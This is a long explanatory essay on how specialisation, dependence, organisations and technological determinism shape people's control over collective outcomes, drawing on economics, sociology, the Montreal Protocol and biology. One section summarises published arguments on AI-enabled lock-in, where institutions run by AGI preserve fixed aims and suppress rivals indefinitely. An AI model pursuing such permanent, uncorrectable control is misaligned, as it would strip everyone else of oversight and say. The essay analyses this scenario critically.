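Downs's theory deals with specialisation in one place, where he observes that people earn their income in one trade but spend it on the products of many. A baker learns about flour tariffs through his work and has a lot to gain from changing them, while his customers would each save pennies. Specialists may therefore have more influence over policy on their own trade and less over everything else.

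The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied to the gloomier conclusions of this literature in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She studied people who shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems, and found that many had escaped the farmers' problem by making rules, watching one another and punishing cheats. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Such rules lasted for centuries, so the villagers had collective control over a long-run outcome.

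The groups in Ostrom's study ranged from about 50 to 15,000 people, and they depended heavily on the resources they shared. She argued that larger systems could work if people built them up from smaller ones. Her evidence is a good reason to doubt that people need a ruler or private property to manage a common pasture, but it applies much less to a country of 50 million, where most people can't watch one another.

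### Power from being needed

Models of dependence start with what people can give or withhold, so it matters what they do for a living. The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the basic rule in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962): A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, or *P*(AB) = *D*(BA). B's dependence increases with how much B wants what A provides and decreases with how easily B could get it elsewhere.

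Emerson gave the example of two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with. They have equal power and take turns choosing games. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A but not B. A now needs B less, and Emerson predicted that A would gradually come to dominate B, although B is as good a playmate as before. In his theory, power is a property of a relationship, so someone can lose it through events that don't involve them.

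The weaker party can respond in four ways:

- They can stop wanting what the other provides.
- They can find another source of it.
- They can make the other want more from them, for example by offering admiration or status.
- They can cut off the other's alternatives, usually by joining with the people who would otherwise compete to supply the same thing.

Emerson regarded the growth of trade unions as an example of the last. A factory owner can replace one worker but may not be able to replace them all.

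Emerson also insisted that two people's power over each other doesn't cancel out when it is equal. Two people who need each other badly can each have much more control over the other than casual friends, who have little. If specialisation makes people more dependent on one another, it could both increase their power over one another and reduce their independence.

His rule gives the direction of these effects but not their size. He reported two experiments in which people conformed more to a group when they cared more about it, and less when other groups accepted them. The results fit the theory, but small laboratory groups are very different from an economy.

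Coleman turned the idea into a system of equations, which he set out at length in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990). A person's power is the total value of everything they control. The value of each thing is the sum, over all people, of how much each person wants it multiplied by that person's power. The two definitions depend on each other, but we can solve the equations together and scale the answers so that everyone's power adds up to 1.

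Suppose A controls all the food, B all the clothing and C all the fuel, and everyone wants the three goods equally. Each good has a value of 1/3, so each person has a power of 1/3. Then D arrives with a machine but wants the same things as everyone else.

| Who supplies the goods | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C supply one each | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| D's machine supplies half the food | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
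| D's machine supplies half of each good | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| D's machine supplies all three goods | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At first the three specialists have equal power because each controls something that the others want just as much. The machine takes this power away even though their skills and needs haven't changed. In the last row, what A, B and C want no longer affects the value of anything, because the model weights wants by power. D might still feed them generously, but they couldn't make D do it. The worry about AI replacing human workers is based on the same logic.

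The equality in the first row also depends on people wanting the goods equally. If everyone wanted food twice as much as clothing or fuel, A would have a power of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each under the same division of labour.

Coleman's model also doesn't show that specialists have more power than generalists. If A, B and C each produced a third of every good, they would also have a power of 1/3 each. Under Emerson's rule, however, specialists have a lot of power over one another, while generalists who can each live on what they make have none. When D arrives, a generalist who keeps his land and tools can still feed himself, but this gives him no say over what D does. A specialist has more leverage than a generalist as long as D needs her, but she has less to fall back on if D doesn't need her.

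A, B and C lose all their power in the last row only because D wants nothing they still have. Suppose D also needs their consent to stay in business, can get it only from them, and gives it a quarter of the total weight D places on everything it wants. If the other three still want only the goods, D's power is 4/5 and theirs is 1/15 each. Their remaining power would come from law or politics and would last only as long as D needed their consent.

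### Handing control to organisations

People also give up control voluntarily. Coleman began "Loss of Power" (1973) with an argument by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means, who had shown that modern organisations split ownership into the right to benefit from something and the right to decide how to use it. Coleman argued that people hand the right to decide to companies and associations, through investment or membership, because they expect larger benefits, but lose power by doing so. He presented methods for calculating this loss and discussed some ways of regaining power.

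How much control people lose depends on how the organisation makes decisions. In a simple example, not from Coleman, suppose 101 people each have complete control of £1,000 and put it into a company where each has one vote. If the balance of opinion is unknown, each has a 1 in 101 chance of deciding what happens to the £101,000. On average, each still controls £1,000, but they have exchanged certain control for a small chance of controlling the whole sum. If the managers ignore the vote, the members have no control, even if the company pays them twice what they could have earned alone.

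Berle and Means had evidence that managers were often in this position. Mizruchi (2004) recounts in *Berle and Means revisited* that they examined the 200 largest American companies outside finance in 1929. In 88 of them, nobody owned as much as a fifth of the shares, the minimum they treated as necessary for control. The largest owner held a majority in only 11% of the 200. Berle and Means feared that managers would answer neither to shareholders nor to the public. After the Second World War, many sociologists concluded instead that breaking up the power of rich owners made society more democratic.

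Later research suggests that managers had less freedom than either side supposed. Mizruchi describes a study of the 500 largest American manufacturers in 1965, which found that falling profits best predicted whether a company would dismiss its chief executive. Whether owners or managers controlled the company made no significant difference. A company could therefore serve its shareholders' interests without any of them directing it, which is close to what Coleman meant by trading control for benefits.

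Coleman's *Authority* describes the most direct way to regain control, which is to withdraw the authority one has granted. People grant authority, by his definition, when they hand over the right to control some of their own actions, and it lasts until they take that right back. An employee hands it over for wages and doesn't need to share the employer's aims. A worwho joins a union lets its representatives bargain for her because she expects them to pursue her interests. Either can leave, but an employee who resigns regains control only over her own time, and the firm carries on if it can replace her. To change what the firm does, she usually needs others to leave with her, which again raises Olson's problem of who bears the burden.

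### Chains of tasks

In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer modelled work in which one mistake can ruin the whole product. He named the theory after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. If a product requires *n* tasks, and the worker on task *i* preserves on average a fraction *q*(*i*) of the product's value, expected output is proportional to all the *q*s multiplied together. When a worker either succeeds or ruins the product, *q* is the chance of success.

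If each worker independently succeeds at a task 99% of the time, the chance that every task goes right is about 90% for ten tasks (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90) and only about 37% for a hundred.

Each worker in the longer chain has a great deal of blocking power. If one stops working, output falls from about 36.6% of the maximum to zero, but if she becomes perfect at her task, it rises only to about 37.0%. Her effort can also change only how much the firm produces, because someone else has chosen the product and the technology.

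Being able to block production doesn't necessarily give a worker leverage. In Kremer's model, workers in the same firm have equal skill and earn equal wages, although any of them could ruin the product. They can't hold out for more because the firm can hire other people with the same skill. But a firm can't replace one good worker with two mediocre ones, so rare skills are worth a lot, and Kremer notes that bottlenecks bring high returns to people with the missing skill.

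The fall from 90% to 37% comes from greater complexity, which often accompanies specialisation but isn't the same thing. A larger *n* means a more complex product, such as a car instead of a bicycle. Kremer explicitly rules out a finer division of labour as the cause, since he sees no reason to expect more mistakes if one worker puts on the bolt and another puts on the nut. We could treat a waiter as doing one task with a 97% chance of success, or three tasks with a 99% chance each, and the result would be the same.

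Industries also form chains. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a later paper on economic development, shows how a problem in one industry can reduce output much further along the chain when industries need one another's products. Its model also assumes that consumers can switch fairly easily between finished goods. Engineers at a power station are therefore likely to have more blocking power than the makers of a particular brand of biscuit.

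The same arithmetic applies to political change if we treat each permission as a task. Suppose a reform needs the agreement of 100 officials, firms and professional bodies, and each is 99% likely to agree, independently of the others. The reform then has only a 37% chance of going ahead. Any one of the 100 can block it, but their combined vetoes make it harder for anyone to bring about the changes they want. If repeal also requires all 100 to agree, those who pass the reform have some protection against their successors undoing it.

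### Agendas, foresight and time

All the voting models above begin after someone has chosen the options, and that choice can matter more than any vote. Suppose three councillors have to choose between a road, a tramway and a park:

- Ann prefers the road, then the tramway, then the park.
- Ben prefers the tramway, then the park, then the road.
- Cath prefers the park, then the road, then the tramway.

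In separate contests, the road beats the tramway by two votes to one, the tramway beats the park, and the park beats the road. If the three councillors, who have equal votes, vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, whoever sets the order can get any result they like, as long as the others vote for what they really prefer. To get the road, the chair puts the tramway against the park first. The tramway wins and then loses to the road.

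The models also leave out mistakes about what is best. If a voter picks the better of two options with probability *q*, and a wrong choice does as much harm as a right one does good, her expected benefit to society is multiplied by 2*q* − 1. On average, someone who is right 60% of the time does a fifth as much good as someone who is always right, and someone who is right half the time does none. Liron and Enoch note that the expected value of a vote could be negative. Specialisation could directly lower *q* if Smith was right that narrow work makes people worse judges.

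These calculations also leave out what happens after the decision. If a law has a 1% chance of repeal each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century, by the same arithmetic as the chain of 100 tasks. If the yearly chance is 5%, that falls to 0.6%. So even a citizen who is certain to decide the vote and to choose well could have a fair amount of control over the next hundred years or almost none, depending on how later voters, governments and rivals respond.

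## Whether competition and technology set the course

People who pass a law can't know what technologies and rivals their successors will face. Some writers think technology and competition largely decide where societies go, however people vote. Two of the best known are the French sociologist Jacques Ellul and the American political theorist Langdon Winner. Critics often group them together, but they made different claims.

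### Ellul and Winner

In *The Technological Society* (1954), Ellul wrote about what he called technique. By this he meant any method that people have worked out rationally to be as efficient as possible, so it includes office routines and advertising as well as machines. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. When one method is clearly more efficient than the others, people adopt it almost automatically. They think they are choosing, but they are only measuring which method works best.
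2. Each new technique makes others possible, and creates problems that only further techniques can solve.
3. Technique therefore grows through countless small improvements by people who have no overall plan, and moral or political objections do little to redirect it.

Ellul denied that he was a fatalist. In a foreword to the American edition, he accepted that the course might change if enough people recognised the threat and resisted it. The first step of his argument is also weaker than it looks, because efficiency depends on what people want. A motorway is efficient for moving lorries but not for giving children somewhere to play, so somebody has to decide which goal matters before anyone can measure efficiency.

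Winner's more modest claim, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), was that people mostly drift. They adopt machines for their immediate uses, and the side effects pile up until they are living in a way that nobody considered as a whole. He also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their aims to suit the means they already have. An electricity company with expensive new power stations, for example, needs customers to use more electricity, so it may advertise electric heaters, lobby its regulator and warn of shortages. Its managers are in charge, but they can hardly choose a smaller system while the company is still paying for the new stations.

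Ellul, then, thinks efficiency determines the course of technology, whereas Winner thinks people could decide it but usually don't. Winner's view is easier to believe, but it's hard to test because almost any outcome looks like drift afterwards. Dotson (2015) builds on Winner by studying how citizens come to see certain technologies as unavoidable, and treats that belief as a political problem. If enough people hold it, nobody organises to stop the technology, and its arrival then seems to confirm the belief.

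### Selection between groups

Neither writer fully explained why a society that dislikes a technology can't just refuse it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered an explanation in "On Technological Determinism" (2015), which he called military-economic adaptationism. It is an argument about selection between groups, the spread of practices because groups that adopt them outcompete or absorb groups that do not:

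1. Groups differ in the technologies they use and in how they organise themselves around them.
2. Some of these arrangements make a group richer or stronger in war.
3. Groups with such arrangements conquer, absorb or outgrow the others, or frighten them into copying.
4. Over time, most of the groups that remain have the successful arrangements, although nobody chose that result.

Suppose five of ten kingdoms ban railways because their landowners hate them. Each ban is a real choice, and a different king might have decided otherwise. But the other five kingdoms can now move an army across the country in two days. A century later they have conquered two of the kingdoms without railways, and the remaining three have hurriedly built their own. A historian studying any one kingdom would find quarrels, personalities and decisions that could have gone either way, even though railways spread across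 the whole continent.

Dafoe thinks both historians could be right, because their accounts apply at different scales. He expects the determinist account to hold best over large areas and long periods, where economic and military competition is strong. Over a few years in one place, people have much more freedom to shape what they build. For the mechanism to work, the technology must also give an advantage large enough to outweigh the groups' other differences, and the groups that refuse it must have no protection, such as an ocean or a powerful ally.

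Japan's rulers restricted firearms after unifying the country around 1600, and with the ocean as a barrier, no foreign army took advantage of this for about two centuries. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed within a few decades. Historians dispute how far the Japanese gave up guns, since many farmers kept theirs to scare off wild boar, so the case is more useful as an illustration of Dafoe's conditions than as evidence for them.

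There is some statistical evidence that rivalry between countries affects how fast they adopt technology. *Technological Change and the International System* used more than 90,000 observations of how countries adopted twenty technologies between 1820 and 2009, and found that they took up new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. This fits the idea that governments adopt technologies out of fear of their rivals, but it doesn't show that a country that refused to adopt them would have lost ground.

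If Dafoe is right, a person's influence often fails the third condition for control, that the effect lasts. For example, a king's ban on railways lasts only until his neighbours invade. This has little to do with specialisation, since groups of herders with few separate trades could wipe one another out in the same way. But specialisation probably increases the competitive pressure, because an economy of specialists can make weapons and goods that generalists can't.

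Selection also constrains only the choices that affect who wins. Competition between countries has allowed Denmark and Singapore, both rich and heavily industrial, to differ greatly in how much they tax people and how freely newspapers can criticise the government.

### Electricity in Japan and Britain

Competition can't explain every arrangement that people are stuck with. In the 1890s, engineers in Tokyo bought 50-hertz generators from Germany, while engineers in Osaka bought 60-hertz generators from the United States. Either frequency worked, and no power line connected the two cities. Each region then built its grid around what it already had, and Japan still has two frequencies. When an earthquake and tsunami shut down power stations in eastern Japan in 2011, companies in the west could send only about a gigawatt because all of it had to pass through a few converter stations.

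This is a clear case of the dilemma that the British academic David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a new technology cheaply but don't know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, it has become expensive to change. A rule in 1896 that everyone use the same frequency would have cost almost nothing, but few people would have seen the point of it. Everyone could see the point in 2011, when half the country would have had to convert its equipment.

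In *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electrification, the American historian Thomas Hughes argued that technical systems gain momentum as they grow, which makes them hard to change. Companies build power stations, factories make motors to suit them, colleges train engineers, and regulators write rules. These groups then have money or skills tied up in the existing system. Hughes thought that a young system mostly reflects the society around it, but does more to shape that society as it matures.

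Hughes thought momentum could be stopped. By his count, London had ten different electricity frequencies on the eve of the First World War, partly because local authorities protected their own supplies. In 1926 Parliament created a board to build a national grid, and the board made 50 hertz the standard, even though this meant converting north-east England from 40. A national government could therefore undo what dozens of towns and companies had done, but it had to pay a good deal more than it would have at the start.

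The engineers in Tokyo and Osaka met two of the conditions for control, because they changed something and the change lasted more than a century, but they lacked foresight, because they had no idea that they were dividing a country in two.

Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people could easily correct later, such as many small power stations instead of a few enormous ones. Other writers emphasise speed. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) connects the dilemma with Larry Downes's claim that technology changes exponentially while legal and social systems change only incrementally. This difference in speed may be a serious problem for some technologies, but it doesn't explain Japan's grid. Officials there had plenty of time to act before the two systems grew large, but they didn't have a strong enough reason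 to do so.

### The Montreal Protocol

The treaty that saved the ozone layer is probably the best evidence that governments can stop a technology with a great deal of momentum. By the 1970s, manufacturers around the world were using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. The main events were:

- *1974.* Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, argue that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone.
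- *1978.* The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans.
- *1985.* Governments agree on the Vienna Convention, which provides for research and monitoring but doesn't limit any chemicals. Two months later, British scientists report severe ozone loss over Antarctica every spring.
- *1987.* Twenty-four countries and the European Community sign the Montreal Protocol, which commits them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.
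- *1990 and 1992.* Governments tighten the treaty until it requires a complete phase-out of CFCs, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones.

It took 13 years to get from the first warning to the treaty, and another 23 to the last of those deadlines.

By Dafoe's mechanism, a country might not want to give up CFCs alone because foreign companies could take its customers. The Protocol reversed this incentive by requiring members to stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed out. A country that refused to join would lose suppliers and export markets. A Multilateral Fund also helped poorer countries with the cost. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* explains that UN agencies and the World Bank carry out the Fund's work. Every country eventually ratified the treaty.

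Substitutes mattered too. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, resisted controls for years but announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it had a good chance of selling the replacements. Many of these weren't ready in 1987, but governments promised to shut down the old market anyway, which gave companies a reason to finish developing them. Some of the replacements, called hydrofluorocarbons, don't damage the ozone layer but trap a lot of heat. Governments agreed to cut these as well in the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which 164 parties have ratified, according to Carbon News.

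The treaty also depended on people with very narrow expertise. People can't see the ozone layer thinning, and connecting it with refrigerators required atmospheric chemistry. Separate panels still advise governments on the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes. Hundreds of experts contribute to the latest scientific review, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). In 2018 scientists who measure trace gases in the air reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards.

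Specialisation enabled people to damage the stratosphere with CFCs and later to stop, neither of which a society of generalists could have done. Most citizens had to trust chemists about the damage, much as Weber's streetcar passenger relied on engineers, so collective control grew while the average person's own say stayed tiny.

The results are good but incomplete. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that countries have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances. It also reports that the World Meteorological Organization had expected the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. In 2026 unusual polar winds produced the largest Antarctic ozone hole in a decade, but a scientist quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the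 air had contained as much of these chemicals as it did in 2000.

The negotiators also made the kind of forecasting mistake that Collingridge described. They exempted ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because they expected production to fall and only about 0.5% to leak. Research from April 2026, described in Down To Earth, found that this use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% of the chemicals leak. If that continues, it could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years.

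CFCs were easier to give up than biological weapons in one respect, since no country could use CFCs to conquer another. Governments banned biological weapons in a 1972 convention that had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous programme to make them. The ban failed, at least in the country where it mattered most. Yet the United States, which had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, did not lose ground, probably because it still had nuclear ones. A state can give up a dangerous technology without falling behind when it has another that serves the same purpose.

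### Choices that might last for millions of years

Even the Montreal Protocol will work only as long as governments keep to it. This reflects a broader objection to the idea that anyone can steer the distant future. Empires, laws and religions have come and gone, and the effects of most people's actions seem to fade eventually.

The philosopher William MacAskill replies to this objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He accepts that societies have been in constant flux, but argues that the causes may soon disappear. Rulers have always died, and they couldn't fix the next generation's values or build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. New inventions and foreign rivals also kept upsetting their plans. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove most of these limits. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but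 always leaves the ball in one slot.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, explain how this might work. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. An institution would then need to do three things:

1. *Preserve its aims.* A written constitution leaves later judges to guess what its authors meant. The institution could instead store an AI system that understands those aims in detail, keep copies in many places, and use digital error correction to stop the copies degrading.
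2. *Carry them out.* AI systems would do all the institution's work. If one of them might have drifted from the original aims, the institution could restart an unaltered copy and ask what it would do, or let several copies vote.
3. *Defend itself.* An institution with overwhelming economic and military power could watch for rivals and stop them before they became dangerous.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution using advanced AI to pursue a fixed goal could do so for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They argue that this is feasible but say little about how likely it is. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the aims its makers intend. The longest estimates also assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution. Finnveden and colleagues concede that perhaps hardly anyone would want an institution whose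 goal they couldn't later change.

MacAskill adds that a group wouldn't need to secure power forever in one step. Leaders who were safe for ten years could use that time to make themselves safe for another twenty, and then for another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it leads to permanent power depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls from one period to the next. If each period is twice as long as the one before and the leaders have a 90% chance of keeping power through each, they have only a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, or about 10,000 years (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). They will almost certainly lose power eventually. But if the risk halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, their chance of never losing power is about 81%.

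If lock-in occurred, the people in power at the time could have more influence over the long run than anyone before them, and everyone born later would have much less. Lock-in would also stop Dafoe's mechanism, because selection between groups requires rival groups. A world government would have no rivals, so it could keep an inefficient policy indefinitely.

MacAskill suggests that even the American Founders might prove to have steered the distant future, if the United States builds superintelligent AI first and new institutions then enforce liberal values. But the Founders could not have foreseen any of this, and their success would depend on a technological race more than two centuries later, so they would have succeeded through luck rather than control.

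### Whether the course of AI is already fixed

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the boldest recent claim that technology sets the course. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water's arrival. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil are themselves trying to speed up technological change. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that, according to the launch announcement quoted in *You Better Mechanize*, develops virtual work environments that AI companies can use to train systems to do people's jobs. They therefore stand to gain if readers believe that full automation is inevitable, and their essay ends with an invitation to apply for a job. Their interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but doesn't make the argument wrong.

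They offer three kinds of evidence:

- *Simultaneous invention.* Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.
- *Convergence.* The Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and professional armies.
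- *Failed restraint.* The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years. Countries limited nuclear power, but only because they could burn coal or gas instead. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and several countries built them.

They conclude from this that nobody can prevent a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. They argue that AI that replaces workers entirely will be such a technology, because a person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms at once. They treat human cloning as a possible exception, but point out that it would take decades to give any country an edge.

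The evidence from invention is sound but limited. If Bell had never lived, people would still have had telephones. This shows that inventors are replaceable, but not whether a society can decline to use what they invent. The evidence from convergence is weaker. Luke Drago, who has his own interest as co-founder of another AI company, Workshop Labs, points out in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never built a cart. He takes this as proof that societies choose their technologies. Spanish conquerors eventually brought carts to Mexico, so the example arguably supports Dafoe's version of determinism better than it supports either side of this dispute.

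Drago also objects that the argument is unfalsifiable. If a technology spreads, the founders of Mechanize can say that its advantages were decisive, and if people give it up, they can say that it wasn't important enough. This is a good objection unless someone can measure the advantage in advance. His counterexample is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with coal. As with the substitutes for CFCs, people made the alternative profitable by deciding to invest in it early. It is uncertain whether anyone could do the same for AI that assists workers, since Drago expects the incentives to build it to weaken as more people lose their jobs.

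His complaint that nobody needs to recruit for an inevitable cause is less convincing. The founders of Mechanize say that people can hasten automation or leave others to do it, so they can hire engineers to hasten it without contradicting themselves. But that makes the timing a choice, and it may be an important one. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a writer who accepts a good deal of technological determinism, uses the British Empire as an example. India, Canada and Australia were all going to become independent, but Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died and millions lost their homes. The reply argues that if full automation is coming, going faster leaves less time to prepare for it.

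The same writer thinks determinism is a reason for alarm, because if the way people produce things shapes how their rulers treat them, citizens could lose their leverage once governments no longer need their work.

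## Specialisation in cells and insect colonies

Selection between groups has gone much further among cells and insects than among people. Most cells in an animal's body can't live outside it, and a lone worker ant doesn't survive for long. Some biologists think human societies are changing in a similar way, so what members lose when a group becomes more complex may matter for people too.

### Major transitions

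In what biologists call a major transition, living things that once reproduced on their own come to reproduce only as part of a larger whole. The examples in *Genetics of a de novo origin of undifferentiated multicellularity* include the first cells, which arose from groups of self-copying molecules, and ant colonies, which arose from separate animals. Multicellular organisms evolved from single cells at least 25 separate times.

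The single-celled green alga *Chlamydomonas* swims with two whip-like tails and reproduces by dividing. Its relative *Volvox* is a hollow ball of about 2,000 cells. Nearly all of them swim but never reproduce, leaving reproduction to a dozen or so larger cells that don't swim. All the cells descend from the same parent cell, so they carry the same genes. A swimming cell can pass on those genes only by keeping the ball alive until the larger cells have divided. Selection has therefore moved from the individual cell to the group, in the sense that a mutation that wears out the swimming cells can spread if it helps the whole ball leave more offspring.

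A cell has no intentions, so it can't have individual control as a councillor can. But biologists can study its autonomy, roughly how well it copes on its own when conditions change. Such autonomy is closer to the forager's ability to feed herself than to her say over where the band camps.

Evolution doesn't always move towards larger groups either. McShea (2015), in *Three Trends in the History of Life*, describes a study that found as many moves back to simpler, more solitary ways of living as moves towards larger groups. The most complex organisms have become more complex over time, but this could happen without any general pressure towards complexity, and bacteria are still widespread.

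### Counting the parts of a cell

A free-living cell has to feed, move, defend itself and reproduce. In an animal, other cells can take over most of these jobs, so each cell might need less equipment. Human red blood cells, an extreme case, lose even their nucleus as they mature. McShea (2002) tested this idea in *A Complexity Drain on Cells in the Evolution of Multicellularity* by comparing free-living cells with the cells of animals and land plants.

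McShea counted kinds of part, mainly from published descriptions and electron microscope pictures. A part could be something floating freely in the cell, something made of different material from its surroundings, or something with a distinct shape. Because authors often don't mention common parts such as mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy, he assumed that every cell had a standard set unless a description said otherwise. He then counted only the extras. These are the averages when doubtful parts are included:

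| Cells | Number in the sample | Average extra kinds of part |
|---|---|---|
| Free-living single cells of many kinds | 26 | 5.54 |
| Choanoflagellates, probably the closest single-celled relatives of animals | 5 | 4.60 |
| Animal cells | 30 | 2.77 |
| Chlorophytes, green algae related to land plants | 10 | 3.90 |
| Land plant cells | 18 | 2.44 |

Animal and plant cells had fewer extra parts than either comparison group, and chance would rarely produce differences this large. The result also held for most narrower definitions of a part. The exception was free-floating parts, where the five choanoflagellates had no extras and animal cells averaged 0.36.

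The figures leave out the standard set, so they don't mean that an animal cell is half as complex as a free-living one. If that set had ten parts, the totals would be about 15.5 for a free-living cell and 12.8 for an animal cell, a drop of 18%. The counts also depend on what earlier biologists chose to describe. Someone describing a new single-celled species has to cover the whole organism, but someone studying a muscle cell may mention only what matters for muscles, which could explain some of the gap.

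The sample is also smaller than it looks, because all animals inherited their many-celled bodies from a common ancestor. Thirty kinds of animal cell are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to thirty, and land plants provide a second. The comparison supports a link between belonging to a complex body and being a simpler cell, but it can't show that cells keep getting simpler as a body gains more cell types.

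### Ants and their colonies

A better test would compare more specialised colonies with less specialised ones. *Individual versus social complexity, with particular reference to ant colonies* (Anderson and McShea, 2001) reviewed what biologists knew about such differences among insects, in traits such as colony size, how workers forage, and polymorphism (differences in body form among members of a colony).

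According to McShea, larger and more tightly organised colonies have more castes, or physical types of worker, and smaller workers. Each caste also tends to have a narrower range of behaviour. In some species, workers have lost whole organs, including their ovaries. But McShea's co-author supplied the evidence on behaviour in a personal communication, and McShea calls the insect evidence anecdotal. The review doesn't give a single figure for how strongly colony complexity correlates with worker simplicity.

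As in human societies, specialisation is also hard to separate from group size. A colony with limited food can raise more workers if each one is small, whether or not they specialise. Many ants are less specialised than the word "caste" suggests. In most species the workers all have similar bodies, and they may switch between foraging, nest repair and other jobs as the colony's needs change.

The most direct evidence comes from bryozoans, tiny sea animals that live joined in colonies. McShea and a colleague counted the anatomical parts of individual members and found fewer, on average, in colonies whose members differed more from one another. This tests the idea better than the comparison of cells does, although it covers only one group of animals.

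### How members lose abilities

The usual explanation for these losses is selection for economy. Suppose a cell uses a tenth of its energy on a structure for catching food, and its neighbours begin to supply all the food it needs. A body whose cells no longer build the structure can use that energy to grow or reproduce, so it may leave more offspring. Mutations can also ruin an unused structure without doing any harm, as they have with the eyes of many cave fish. In 2015 McShea admitted that he knew of no positive evidence that selection for economy had caused the losses he found, although it was the only plausible explanation he could offer.

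Some species of bacteria in the open ocean have lost the genes for making substances they need, apparently because other species leak enough of them into the water. The bacteria use fewer resources this way but depend on their neighbours. Mitochondria descend from bacteria that once lived alone, and some of their former genes are now in the nucleus of the cell that contains them.

A member can also keep an ability while the rest of the group prevents it from using it. Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. In a colony with a queen, hardly any of these eggs survive, because other workers eat them. The biologist Francis Ratnieks worked out why in 1988. On the standard scale of relatedness, a worker's relatedness to different males is:

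- *Her own son:* 1/2
- *A full sister's son:* 3/8
- *The queen's son:* 1/4
- *A half-sister's son:* 1/8

If the queen has mated with ten males and each has fathered a tenth of the workers, about a tenth of a worker's nestmates are her full sisters and the rest are half-sisters. Her average relatedness to their sons is therefore 0.1 × 3/8 + 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.15, compared with 0.25 to the queen's sons. Her genes spread most if she lays her own eggs and eats other workers' eggs. But when thousands of workers do this, almost none of them raises a son.

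If the queen had mated only once, all the workers would be full sisters. Each would be more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, and so would have less reason to destroy the eggs other workers lay.

The threat of other workers destroying their eggs also seems to discourage workers from laying. Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared ten species of bees and wasps in 2006 and found that fewer workers laid eggs in species where nestmates were better at destroying them. When a honeybee colony loses its queen and can't replace her, many workers start to lay. Fire ant workers have lost this ability, and no change in circumstances can restore it, because they have no ovaries.

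Bodies have a similar problem with cells that multiply for their own benefit. A body needs new cells, so some must keep the ability to divide, which leaves it vulnerable to cancer. A cancer cell has a kind of blocking power, because its descendants can kill the body, but it can't direct what the body does.

Biologists disagree about how much complex organisms owe to suppressing such conflicts. Early in development, many animals set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm, which leaves the other cells little chance of reproducing. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* found that organisms that do this have more cell types. However, the pattern came mostly from animals and could be due to more flexible development instead of less conflict. Starting each generation from a single cell should also reduce conflict, because all the cells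 then share the same genes, but it was not associated with greater complexity.

### Whether human brains have shrunk

If people lose abilities in the way cells do, their bodies might show signs of it. DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) argued that they do in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*. They collected 985 measurements of the space inside skulls, from fossil apes to recent humans, and looked for dates when the trend changed. Brains grew for most of the past two million years, but in this analysis they began to shrink about 3,000 years ago, 50 times faster than they had grown.

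DeSilva and colleagues suggested that people needed less brainpower once they could rely on knowledge stored by others and on group decisions. They compared this with ant colonies, which solve problems that no single ant could. They rejected smaller bodies as the explanation because other research had put the effect at only 22 millilitres, less than a fifth of the estimated fall in brain volume.

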